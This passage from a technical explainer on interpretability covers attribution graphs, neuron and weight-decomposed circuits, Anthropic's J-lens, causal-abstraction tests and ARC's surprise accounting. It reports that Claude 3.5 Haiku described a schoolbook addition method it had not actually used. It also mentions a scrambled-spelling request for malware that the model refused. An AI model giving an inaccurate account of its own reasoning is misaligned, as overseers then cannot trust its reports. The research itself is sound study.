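To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add back the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's version of it. These differences appear in the graph as unlabelled error nodes. They also record the original model's attention patterns and normalisation factors on that prompt and hold them fixed. The altered model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute that output differently.

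With attention and normalisation fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum. Every earlier feature contributes its activation multiplied by a weight, and the error nodes and the prompt's tokens contribute too. Here is an example with made-up numbers for a feature that makes the model more likely to say "Austin":

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
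| Say a capital | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Dallas | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Error nodes | | | 0.4 |

The total is 3.0, so Texas accounts for half of it and Dallas for 10%. If Dallas also supplies 80% of the input to the Texas feature, it indirectly accounts for another 40% of the total. A node's overall influence is the sum of its influence along every route to the answer.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so the researchers next prune the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the answer. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. They then label the remaining features, mainly by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

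The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by working out that the state is Texas and then finding the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contains both routes:

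```
Dallas                  → Texas
capital                 → say a capital
Texas + say a capital   → say Austin
Dallas                  → Austin   (shortcut)
```

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model continued with something other than a capital.

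In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the intermediate result. They asked the model the same question about Oakland to find the features for California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

We would expect this if the model had a variable for the state and a separate step that looks up its capital, as in `capital_of(state_of("Dallas"))`. But that line of code leaves out the shortcut. The model adds up evidence from several routes, whereas a program would normally follow one. The lookup step also seems to work better for some values than others, since the researchers sometimes had to inject features more strongly when those features didn't represent a US state.

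### Adding 36 and 59

Pupils usually learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing down the 5, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Haiku does something different. One group of features estimates the size of the sum, so that "about 36 plus about 60" leads to "about 92". Another group works out the last digit, so that "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to "ends in 5". Together they point to 95. A simplified version of the method is:

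```python
def add(a, b):
    near = rough_sum(a, b)               # about 92
    last = LAST_DIGIT[a % 10, b % 10]    # 6 and 9 give 5
    return min(range(last, 200, 10), key=lambda n: abs(n - near))
```

The last line chooses the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. This gives the right answer whenever the rough sum is off by less than 5. Because nothing is carried, the two calculations can run in parallel, whereas the schoolbook method needs the carried 1 to finish adding the tens. The real graph also has a route of medium precision, and its features make particular answers more likely instead of searching through a list. Ameisen and colleagues consider these features essentially high- and low-precision versions of addition with circles, the method other researchers have proposed for language models.

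When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. That is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but Haiku had not used it. The researchers traced how it produced 95 in that conversation too and found the same features as before. According to them, the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to add by a separate process.

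The model needs the table of last digits because a feature only adds up its inputs and is active if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a single feature had to detect every pair of numbers that adds up to 5, using a score f for the first number and a score g for the second. To be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it needs f(1) + g(4) and f(2) + g(3) to be above the threshold. But f(1) + g(3) and f(2) + g(4) use the same four scores, so at least one of them must be above the threshold too, and the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore needs an intermediate step with features for particular combinations, such as 6 and 9.

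Interventions confirmed that the two routes are largely separate. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the last-digit route weakened, but the estimate of about 92 remained. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But suppressing "ends in 9" produced 91, where the same reasoning would predict 92, so the description does not predict every mistake.

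The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts without sums. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year of publication. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature therefore behaves like a subroutine the model uses for several purposes.

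### Where circuit tracing fails

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and the researchers think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms even in these.

Error nodes are part of the problem. In a representative graph from the 18-layer model, the researchers could trace about 61% of the influence on the answer through features back to the words of the prompt. The other 39% started at error nodes, which affect the answer but have no recorded cause. The errors are worse on unusual text, and unusual prompts are often the ones people most want explained. When someone used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malware, it refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the reason for the refusal.

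A second gap comes from holding attention fixed. Suppose the prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph has an arrow from the first "Sally" to the prediction. The model presumably attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it, but the graph doesn't show this. The simple description of an induction head includes this step, so here the newer method explains less than an older one.

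The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the option labelled B but doesn't show how the model selected 1945 as the right year. Explaining why a query matches a key requires looking at pairs of features, and there are far more pairs than features. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a way to explain attention patterns like this and add the explanations to the graphs.

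Graphs also normally show only active features, although inactive ones can matter. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are on by default, and familiar names switch them off. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a graph would have to include the features that his name switched off.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* independently tested the method on a task that other researchers had already partly explained, in which GPT-2 Small continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Those researchers had found neurons that favour years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's transcoder also had features that favoured larger numbers, but some ignored the starting year. One promoted 62 even when the war had started in 1790. Another was useful only for wars starting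 between 1706 and 1714. A transcoder can therefore produce features that make sense but divide the computation differently from the model's neurons.

### A record of one run

Programmers sometimes record each step that a program takes on a particular input, which they call an execution trace. For a 30 kg parcel going abroad, a trace of the postage function would be:

```
abroad is true     → rate = 9
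30 > 20 is true    → rate = 4.5
4.5 × 30           → 135
```

This explains the price of that parcel but, like the formula for a single linear region, it doesn't describe the rest of the program.

An attribution graph covers only one prompt, just as a trace covers only one run. It is less complete than a trace, which records every step exactly, because its error nodes stand for parts of the computation it doesn't explain. It also treats attention patterns as fixed, so it doesn't show how the model computed them. In this respect it is like a trace that records which branch a program took but not the condition it checked.

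To get from traces to a program, researchers need connections that hold for every prompt. The weights between a transcoder's features partly provide these, but Ameisen and colleagues found them mostly hard to understand. One reason is that interference in the residual stream creates strong connections even between features that are never active together. Leaving out such pairs helps, but it can also remove real connections, such as when one feature always prevents another from being active.

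Addition was an exception. When the researchers considered only features active on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, most of the connections made sense. Features for "ends in 5", for example, receive input from those for "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 8". For this narrow task, the researchers could go beyond individual traces and recover something closer to the general method.

### Circuits made of neurons

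A circuit whose nodes are the model's own neurons needs no substitute and has no error nodes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation Transluce use such circuits to study how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do".

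To find the important neurons, they compare each sentence with a version that needs the other verb form:

```
importance = (activation in this sentence − activation in the other version) × slope
```

The slope measures how much a small change in the neuron shifts the model's preference for one verb over the other. To calculate it, they freeze attention, normalisation and the multipliers in the Swish function, much as Golden did. They then test the result on the unmodified model by keeping the most important neurons and fixing all the others at their average activations.

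About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to reproduce its preference almost perfectly. Fixing only those 200 at their averages removed nearly all of the preference. Arora and colleagues found that circuits had to be about 100 times larger when built from the individual numbers in each MLP's output vector, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Earlier studies that concluded neurons make poor circuits had used these output numbers.

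They also repeated the question about Dallas and found small groups of neurons that connect a city to its state. Changing these neurons changed the model's answer. A circuit of 200 neurons is much easier to read than the tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons that some models need per token to keep nearly all their accuracy. But it explains only the choice between two forms of a verb. It also doesn't explain attention, which has to carry the information that "athlete" is singular past the plural "managers".

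Transcoders and neurons may often lead to the same circuit. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In late layers, features that closely matched a single neuron accounted for more than half of all feature activity. The other features varied more from one training run to the next, which suggests many of them reflect how the transcoder happened to learn.

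Some of those other features are still useful. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that respond to particular two-word phrases. They found one in the transcoder for 75.6% of the phrases, but almost none among the neurons of ordinary MLPs. Neurons therefore describe the model more directly, while transcoder features can be used to name finer distinctions.

### Circuits made of decomposed weights

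A third approach divides up the weights instead of the activations. Earlier methods of this kind usually needed extra training to find the parts. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by approximating a weight matrix W as the product of two matrices, A and B, in which most entries are zero. This creates a row of new units between A and B. Each unit combines a few of the matrix's inputs into one number, which then affects a few of the matrix's outputs. A unit with 20 inputs and 30 outputs, for example, describes 600 connections with 50 numbers.

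The procedure limits the number of nonzero entries, then searches for the A and B that best reproduce the original matrix's outputs on sample text. Another version compares the matrices directly and needs no text. Researchers can then build a circuit from the units as they would from neurons, by ranking the units, keeping the most important ones and fixing the rest at their average values.

Yan and colleagues tested their method on tasks such as choosing a later year or the right pronoun. They compared it with transcoders and other methods that reproduced the model about equally well. Their method used less than 1% as much data, and its circuits typically needed fewer connections to perform a task equally well. It worked on models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, though they replaced only one matrix in that model. In GPT-2 Small, they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices, after adjusting the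 nonzero entries to compensate for accumulated errors.

These are good results for finding small circuits with little compute, but a small circuit isn't necessarily readable. Someone still has to work out what each unit represents. That is harder when a unit reads individual numbers in the residual stream, because we have less reason to expect one of those numbers to have its own meaning than we do for a neuron.

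### Reading words from activations

In July 2026 Anthropic took a different approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its researchers looked for activation patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. They call their tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens:

```
J      = average of  ∂(final vector at t′) / ∂(activation at t),  for t′ ≥ t
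words  = softmax(U · normalise(J · h))
```

The derivative in the first line is a matrix called a Jacobian. It shows how a small change to an activation at position t would change the model's final vector at the same position or a later one. For each layer, the researchers average these matrices over many positions in 1,000 prompts. Each of Golden's matrices applies to one prompt, so it mixes a pattern's general meaning with its use in that context. Averaging reduces the effect of context and leaves the pattern's general tendency to lead to certain words.

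The second line applies the average matrix to an activation, h, and then uses U, the model's token table, to turn the result into a ranked list of tokens. In effect, each token has its own direction in latent space at each layer.

The "J-space" is the set of points produced by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It isn't a flat slice of the latent space, because all the directions together may cover every dimension. In the earlier example, the three directions for French, recipes and chess together cover their whole plane, but using one at a time produces only three rays.

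When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, similar swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

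The lens can also show a sequence of steps. When Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reaches the top of the list first, then 42, and then 49 in the last layers.

The model can use the same pattern in several calculations. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Swaps were less reliable across a wider range of topics, working in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. They tended to fail when the lens had shown the original concept only weakly, which was often the case for number words.

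The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the model's activations at any layer the researchers measured, but it has a disproportionately large effect on reasoning. In another test, they found the pattern for an unspoken intermediate answer without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part had only 10% to 15% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it changed the final answer as expected on 61% of questions, compared with 28% for the outside part. When the researchers also prevented swapping the outside part from affecting the J-space later on, the 28% fell to 6%.

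### What the model can and cannot put into words

To find out what depends on the J-space, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens patterns at each position across a range of layers in Sonnet 4.5. They kept the patterns for words the model was about to say, so that the removal would affect its reasoning more than its ability to produce an answer.

| Little or no effect | Performance fell well below that of Haiku 4.5 |
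|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Two-step questions |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Trivia questions without options |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Summaries and translation |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Analogies and simple ciphers |
| Finding the odd one out | Writing sonnets |

With the strongest version of this ablation, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. The model also did worse on mathematics problems, but much less so if it could write out its working, perhaps because the written text stores intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space to the information that people can consciously report and use, but takes no position on whether Claude feels anything.

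The same information can be inside the J-space for one task and outside it for another. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked it to name the language, it answered "French", and when they asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

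The researchers found a similar division in the line-break task. When the model continued a text with lines of limited width, the lens showed no numbers, and changing the number patterns had no effect on where the model broke the line. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model can therefore use a character count to break a line without putting that count in the J-space, and can bring it into the J-space when a question requires it.

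The part of the computation that the model can put into words thus seems to consist mainly of concepts and intermediate results that it has to report or use in a further step. Grammar, fluent continuation and routine line breaks mostly run outside it. The boundary is approximate because the lens detects patterns tied to single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens to express could count as outside the J-space even if the model can talk about it.

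Identifying a result also doesn't explain how the model computed it. The lens shows 21 and 42 on the way to 49, but not how the model added 4 and 17. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it answered 95, but its explanation of the method left out both the rough estimate and the table of last digits.

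## Testing whether a description is true of the network

Researchers' descriptions of a network can be readable but wrong, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) follows Ayonrinde and Jaburi in calling a description behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. Haiku's account was only behaviourally faithful.

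Researchers have four main tests, each more demanding than the last. They can compare the description's outputs with the network's, remove parts of the network, swap activations between inputs, or use the description to calculate the network's accuracy without running it on samples.

### Comparing outputs and removing parts

A handmade network with five neurons is enough to show how the first three tests work. It takes two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and computes whether they differ, a function called exclusive or (XOR).

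```
layer 1:  neither = ReLU(1 − x − y)
          both    = ReLU(x + y − 1)
          copy    = ReLU(x)
layer 2:  only_x  = ReLU(copy − neither − both)
          only_y  = ReLU(1 − copy − neither − both)
answer:   yes if only_x + only_y > ½
```

| x, y | neither | both | copy | only_x | only_y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
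| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |

The description `x != y` gives the right answer for all four inputs, so it passes the first test. But every correct program for XOR also passes, whatever its steps. Similarly, the Clock and Pizza methods for modular addition give the same answers as each other. The test is even weaker for a large network, because nobody can try every input.

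Ablation tests which parts of a network matter. Suppose a researcher sets `copy` to zero. This makes `only_x` zero for every input, so the researcher removes `only_x` as well. The remaining three neurons still give the right answer every time, because `only_y` has become ReLU(1 − neither − both), which is 1 whenever the inputs differ. In the full network, `only_y` means "y is 1 and x is 0", but the researcher might conclude from the ablated network that it means "the inputs differ". The ablation changed the neuron's role, as Drori found with some circuits in weight-sparse transformers.

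### Swapping activations between inputs

A description with named variables also implies what should happen if one of them had a different value. Researchers can test this by patching. They take the activations that supposedly hold the variable from a run on another input and copy them into the original run. They then make the same replacement in the description and compare its answer with the network's. Replacing Texas with California in Haiku's activations was a test of this kind.

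Suppose the description of the handmade network is "the inputs differ unless `neither` or `both` is 1". A researcher runs the network on (0, 0) and replaces `neither` with its value for (1, 1), which is 0. Now `neither` and `both` are 0, so the answer should be yes if the description is true. The network does output yes, because `only_y` is now 1. This test is more informative than comparing outputs, since the normal answer to both (0, 0) and (1, 1) is no.

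A description is a causal abstraction of a network if some map translates the network's activations into the description's variables, and changing the activations has the same effect as making the corresponding change to the variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives several versions of this definition, which differ in the maps and changes they allow. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of cases in which the network and the description give the same answer after values from another input are swapped into both.

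The description above scores 100%, but so does "the inputs differ if `only_x` or `only_y` is 1", which has different variables and a different last step. The two are compatible in this network because they describe successive layers of one computation. Someone who had found only one of them would have an incomplete description despite its perfect score, since neither includes `copy`.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

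*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts how many explanations pass such tests for a network trained to compute XOR. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for an exhaustive search.

They first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the neurons and connections that still compute XOR when the rest of the network is removed. They found 85 that made no mistakes. They then tried to interpret every neuron in each circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. An interpretation counted as consistent if translating a neuron's inputs into zeros and ones and applying the gate gave the same result as running the neuron and translating its output. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

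The number is large partly because a neuron's activation has no built-in threshold for counting as true. If x and y are each 0 or 1, a neuron that computes ReLU(x + y) has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if we count anything above ½ as true, and an AND gate if we set the threshold at 1½. Each choice can lead to further choices in the next layer.

The team also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that might hold its variables. There are 56 formulas for XOR that would fit into a network of this depth. They tested only two, and both matched the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in a total of 159 ways.

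The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

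Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By that definition, the two descriptions of the handmade network are incompatible, although a fuller description would include both. Some of the XOR network's 45,702 explanations may likewise be parts of a fuller description. But the tests researchers commonly use don't require a fuller description, so passing them perfectly is weak evidence that an explanation is the right one.

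### Matching any network to any algorithm

In a large network, a variable may lie along a direction that mixes many neurons, so researchers apply a reversible map to a layer's activations before swapping. The map turns the activations into the same number of new coordinates, and the researchers assign some of them to each variable in the description. They swap those coordinates, apply the map in reverse and let the network continue from the result. The map is usually a rotation, which an automatic procedure adjusts until the network and the description agree as often as possible.

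Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network, at least for swaps between real inputs, under five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
2. Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
3. Every layer has some possible activations that lead to each possible output.
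4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second condition means that a layer's activations uniquely identify the input. An arbitrary map can therefore act as an enormous table that matches each input's activations to the values the algorithm's variables should have. After a swap, the reversed map turns the new combination of values into activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The third condition ensures that such activations exist. All the steps of the algorithm are in the table, and the network does little more than identify the input.

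Only the fifth condition concerns what the network has learned, and in experiments even that turned out to be unnecessary. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a language model should complete with "Juana". Their algorithm had one variable, which records whether the giver was the first or the second person named. With a small neural network as the map, the interchange intervention accuracy was 100% even for language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

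However, the map had not learned a general rule. Its accuracy was low when the researchers tested it on names that were not in its training data. Testing on new kinds of input can therefore expose a map that has memorised its answers, but it isn't a complete safeguard, because the maps did work on new sentences with familiar names.

### Three ways to respond

One response is to restrict the map. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only rotations, the score rose during training at about the same time as the language model learned the task, as one would hope. They recommend this restriction when there is good reason to think that the network represents the relevant features along straight directions. But there is growing evidence that networks represent some features in other ways, which a rotation would miss. Even rotations allow a lot of freedom, since a rotation of a 1,024-dimensional space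 has 523,776 adjustable numbers. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the map may have been doing part of the task. A restriction also doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, because Méloux and colleagues found thousands without any elaborate map.

A second response is to charge for the length of an explanation, including any map it needs. An enormous lookup table would then be expensive. Gauderis and colleagues base their version on the principle of minimum description length:

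```
total length = length of the explanation
             + length of the corrections that make it match the model
```

In the earlier example, where parcels of exactly 17.3 kg are free, the old postage function plus one line for the exception would have a low total. A table of every price would need no corrections but would be much longer, and an empty explanation would need a correction for every price.

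Gauderis and colleagues prefer to set a limit on the errors first and then look for the shortest explanation within it, because researchers have complete access to the model. The limit applies to every part of the model as well as to the final output. Each part's explanation must be detailed enough to reconstruct approximately what the part does, which rules out labels such as "a mathematical function".

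A short description can still be hard to understand. Gauderis and colleagues therefore divide a description's length into the bits needed to describe the parts and their connections, and the bits needed to relate the parts to concepts that people have. If rewriting a description saves 500 bits on the parts and connections, but the new parts take 800 more bits to explain, the rewriting has made the explanation worse. This rule is sensible, but the number of bits needed to explain the parts depends on the reader, and nobody has a standard way to measure it. Gauderis and colleagues propose giving shorter codes to structures that we expect people to find readable, such as sparse ones, so the result depends on how accurate that expectation is.

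Comparing the lengths of explanations also doesn't always identify a single best one. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one, and they doubt that a single extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm.

The last response is to accept several explanations if they let people predict and control the network. Physicists do something similar with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Accepting several explanations is reasonable as long as they make the same predictions for the inputs and changes that someone cares about. If one implies that a repair will work and another implies that it won't, testing the repair is a way to decide between them.

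### Counting surprises

ARC has proposed a stricter standard called surprise accounting. The idea is that a good explanation should make a fact about a network unsurprising without relying on too many coincidences of its own. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin landing on heads has a surprise of one bit. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives this formula:

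```
total surprise = surprise of the explanation
               + surprise of the fact, given the explanation
```

The first term counts the things that had to turn out a certain way for the explanation to work. The second measures how unlikely the fact still seems given the explanation.

The main example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It consists of two halves, which use the same inputs and meet at a final gate. It looks random, but its output is true for all 256 possible inputs. Here is how the total surprise falls as someone notices more of the circuit's structure:

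| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs is true three quarters of the time, so the second explanation leaves 256 × log₂(4/3) bits. The pattern of NOT gates hardly changes the total, but together with the last observation, it means one half always computes the opposite of the other. The final gate therefore computes "A or not A", which is always true.

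For a trained network, the fact to explain is usually its accuracy. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total surprise is no greater than the amount of optimisation used to select the network, with both measured in bits. For example, choosing the best of about a million random networks takes 20 bits of optimisation. By this standard, a lookup table can fully explain memorised facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber, if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

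ARC's ten-weight network, which finds the smaller of two numbers, has a total of about 40 bits. ARC gets this figure by adding up the checks in its explanation:

- **14 bits** for the signs of the ten weights, and for whether each of the four weights between the neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size.
- **4 bits** for which of the two coefficients is larger in each of the four main regions.
- **About 22 bits** for the near equality of the coefficients in the two thin wedges. They match to within one part in 2¹¹, which accounts for 11 bits per wedge.

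The explanation predicts the error rate almost exactly, so it leaves close to zero bits of surprise. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that training applied, because training probably had to make the coefficients in the wedges nearly equal. This is an informed guess, since ARC hasn't measured the optimisation separately. In a much deeper network, checking every region would involve so many coincidences that the total would far exceed the number of bits in the weights.

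### Matching the accuracy of sampling

ARC also has an easier standard, which it now uses more often. An estimate of a network's accuracy based on its structure must be at least as accurate as one made by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computing. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, running it on 10,000 random inputs gives an estimate that is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points.

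The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that a network's unchecked behaviour resembles its checked behaviour, though ARC has no formal definition of the term. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a network whose average output should be 0 according to a rough analysis of its structure. Someone runs it on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would suggest an average of 1. A mechanistic estimate would keep an average of 0 for the unchecked inputs, giving 100/2ⁿ overall, until someone found a structural reason for the ones.

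This test can also mislead. An estimate for one network might be close by luck, so ARC adds noise to the weights and averages the squared error over many altered versions. An explanation could also include the right number without explaining it. To prevent this, ARC requires a good explanation to help answer many randomly chosen questions about the network.

### Networks with 32 and 432 weights

The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has four neurons and 32 weights. It finds the position of the second-largest of three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region separately. They can estimate the network's accuracy about as efficiently as sampling does, but they are less sure that their explanation meets the standard of surprise accounting. They also used what they had learned to build a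 version that is right 99.99% of the time.

The next network that ARC studied closely has 16 neurons and 432 weights. It does the same task for lists of ten numbers, with an accuracy of 95.3%. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. After some rescaling, they approximately follow these rules each time the network reads a new number, x:

```
n2 ← ReLU(n2 + n4)                 largest number before x
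n4 ← ReLU(x − n2 − n4)             how far x exceeds that number
n7 ← ReLU(n2 + n4 − x)             how far x falls short of it
n6 ← ReLU(n2 − x)                  the same, ignoring the number just before x
n1 ← ReLU(n2 + n4 + n6 − n7 − x)   the same, ignoring the number before that
```

All the values on the right come from the previous step, and the largest number counts as 0 if every number so far is negative. Suppose the list begins 3, 5, 4, 1. When the network reads the 1, n7 is 4 because the largest earlier number is 5. But n1 is 3, because it leaves out the 5 and the next largest number is 4. Leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the maximum, so these neurons hold useful information for the task.

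ARC extended the idea to a handmade network with 22 neurons, which leaves out each of the ten numbers in turn and calculates the maximum of the rest. Its accuracy is 99%, better than the trained network's. But although the handmade network is readable, it doesn't explain how the trained network does the task. ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those of the handmade one. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons also have many more connections than the five ARC had explained, and the errors in ARC's approximations grow as the neurons get more complex. ARC therefore couldn't use its partial understanding to estimate the trained network's accuracy as well as sampling does.

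The Alignment Research Center published this as a challenge to other researchers. Several people who took it up found more of the network's structure. One reported that the network always gave the right answer if they set every number except the two largest to zero, and that removing almost any neuron greatly reduced its accuracy. By late September 2026, the center had not announced a solution on its website, and nobody else appears to have published one.

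### Estimates for random networks

Research has progressed further on networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of such networks without running them. They describe each layer's activations by their averages, how they vary together and, where necessary, how far they depart from a bell curve. They then use these statistics to calculate the same ones for the next layer. For example, if the input to a ReLU follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

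For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method was more accurate than sampling across a ten-million-fold range in the amount of computation used. It sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. But the method depends on the weights being random. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains that training can make particular departures from the bell curve important, and that the method would need information about which ones to track. ARC is still working on this.

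Deeper random networks are also difficult. In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd organised a separate contest to improve these estimates. The networks in the first phase had 32 layers of 256 neurons, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. One participant, jamesrahenry, wrote in *predicting a network without running* that sampling was still the best approach in that phase.

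The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to find the structure of trained networks by watching it form during training. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers acknowledges that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of using such structure to improve an estimate. He says continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag".

### Whether this asks too much

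Programmers rarely ask this much of source code. A chess program has source code even if nobody can calculate from it how often the program will win, and programmers would find that out by having it play some games. Even a complete description may offer no shortcut to the result, as Rule 30 suggests, and people who know a program well usually still test it on a sample of inputs. So the failure to match sampling on the 432-weight network doesn't rule out a source-level description of it.

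In another way, ARC asks for less than a source-level description provides, because only an algorithm would have to use the explanation. ARC expects that a full explanation of a network might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. A readable description is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to pass ARC's test.

Still, it is reasonable for ARC to ask why the 432-weight network is right 95.3% of the time. Someone who reads the four-line sorting program from earlier can see why it works for every list of different numbers, without testing any. People also commonly read source code to find faults, and a reader of the postage function can tell which parcels it will price oddly. But knowing what five of the 432-weight network's 16 neurons do doesn't tell anyone which lists it will get wrong.

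## Reasoning from a description to behaviour on new inputs

A true description of part of a network may not be enough to predict what the network will do with a new input. Even a program's complete source code does not always let a reader predict how the program will behave on one.

### What source code leaves open

A person can answer some questions about every possible parcel by reading the postage function. For example, every parcel between 20 and 40 kg going abroad costs less to send than a 20 kg one.

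No general method can answer such questions for all programs. Henry Gordon Rice proved this in his doctoral dissertation of 1951. Rice's theorem covers any property that concerns what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide for every program whether it has such a property. (Properties of the text, such as whether it contains an `if`, are easy to check, and the theorem doesn't cover them.)

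To see why, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever returns a negative number. Someone could then give it this function, where P is any program at all:

```python
def test(x):
    run(P)
    return -1
```

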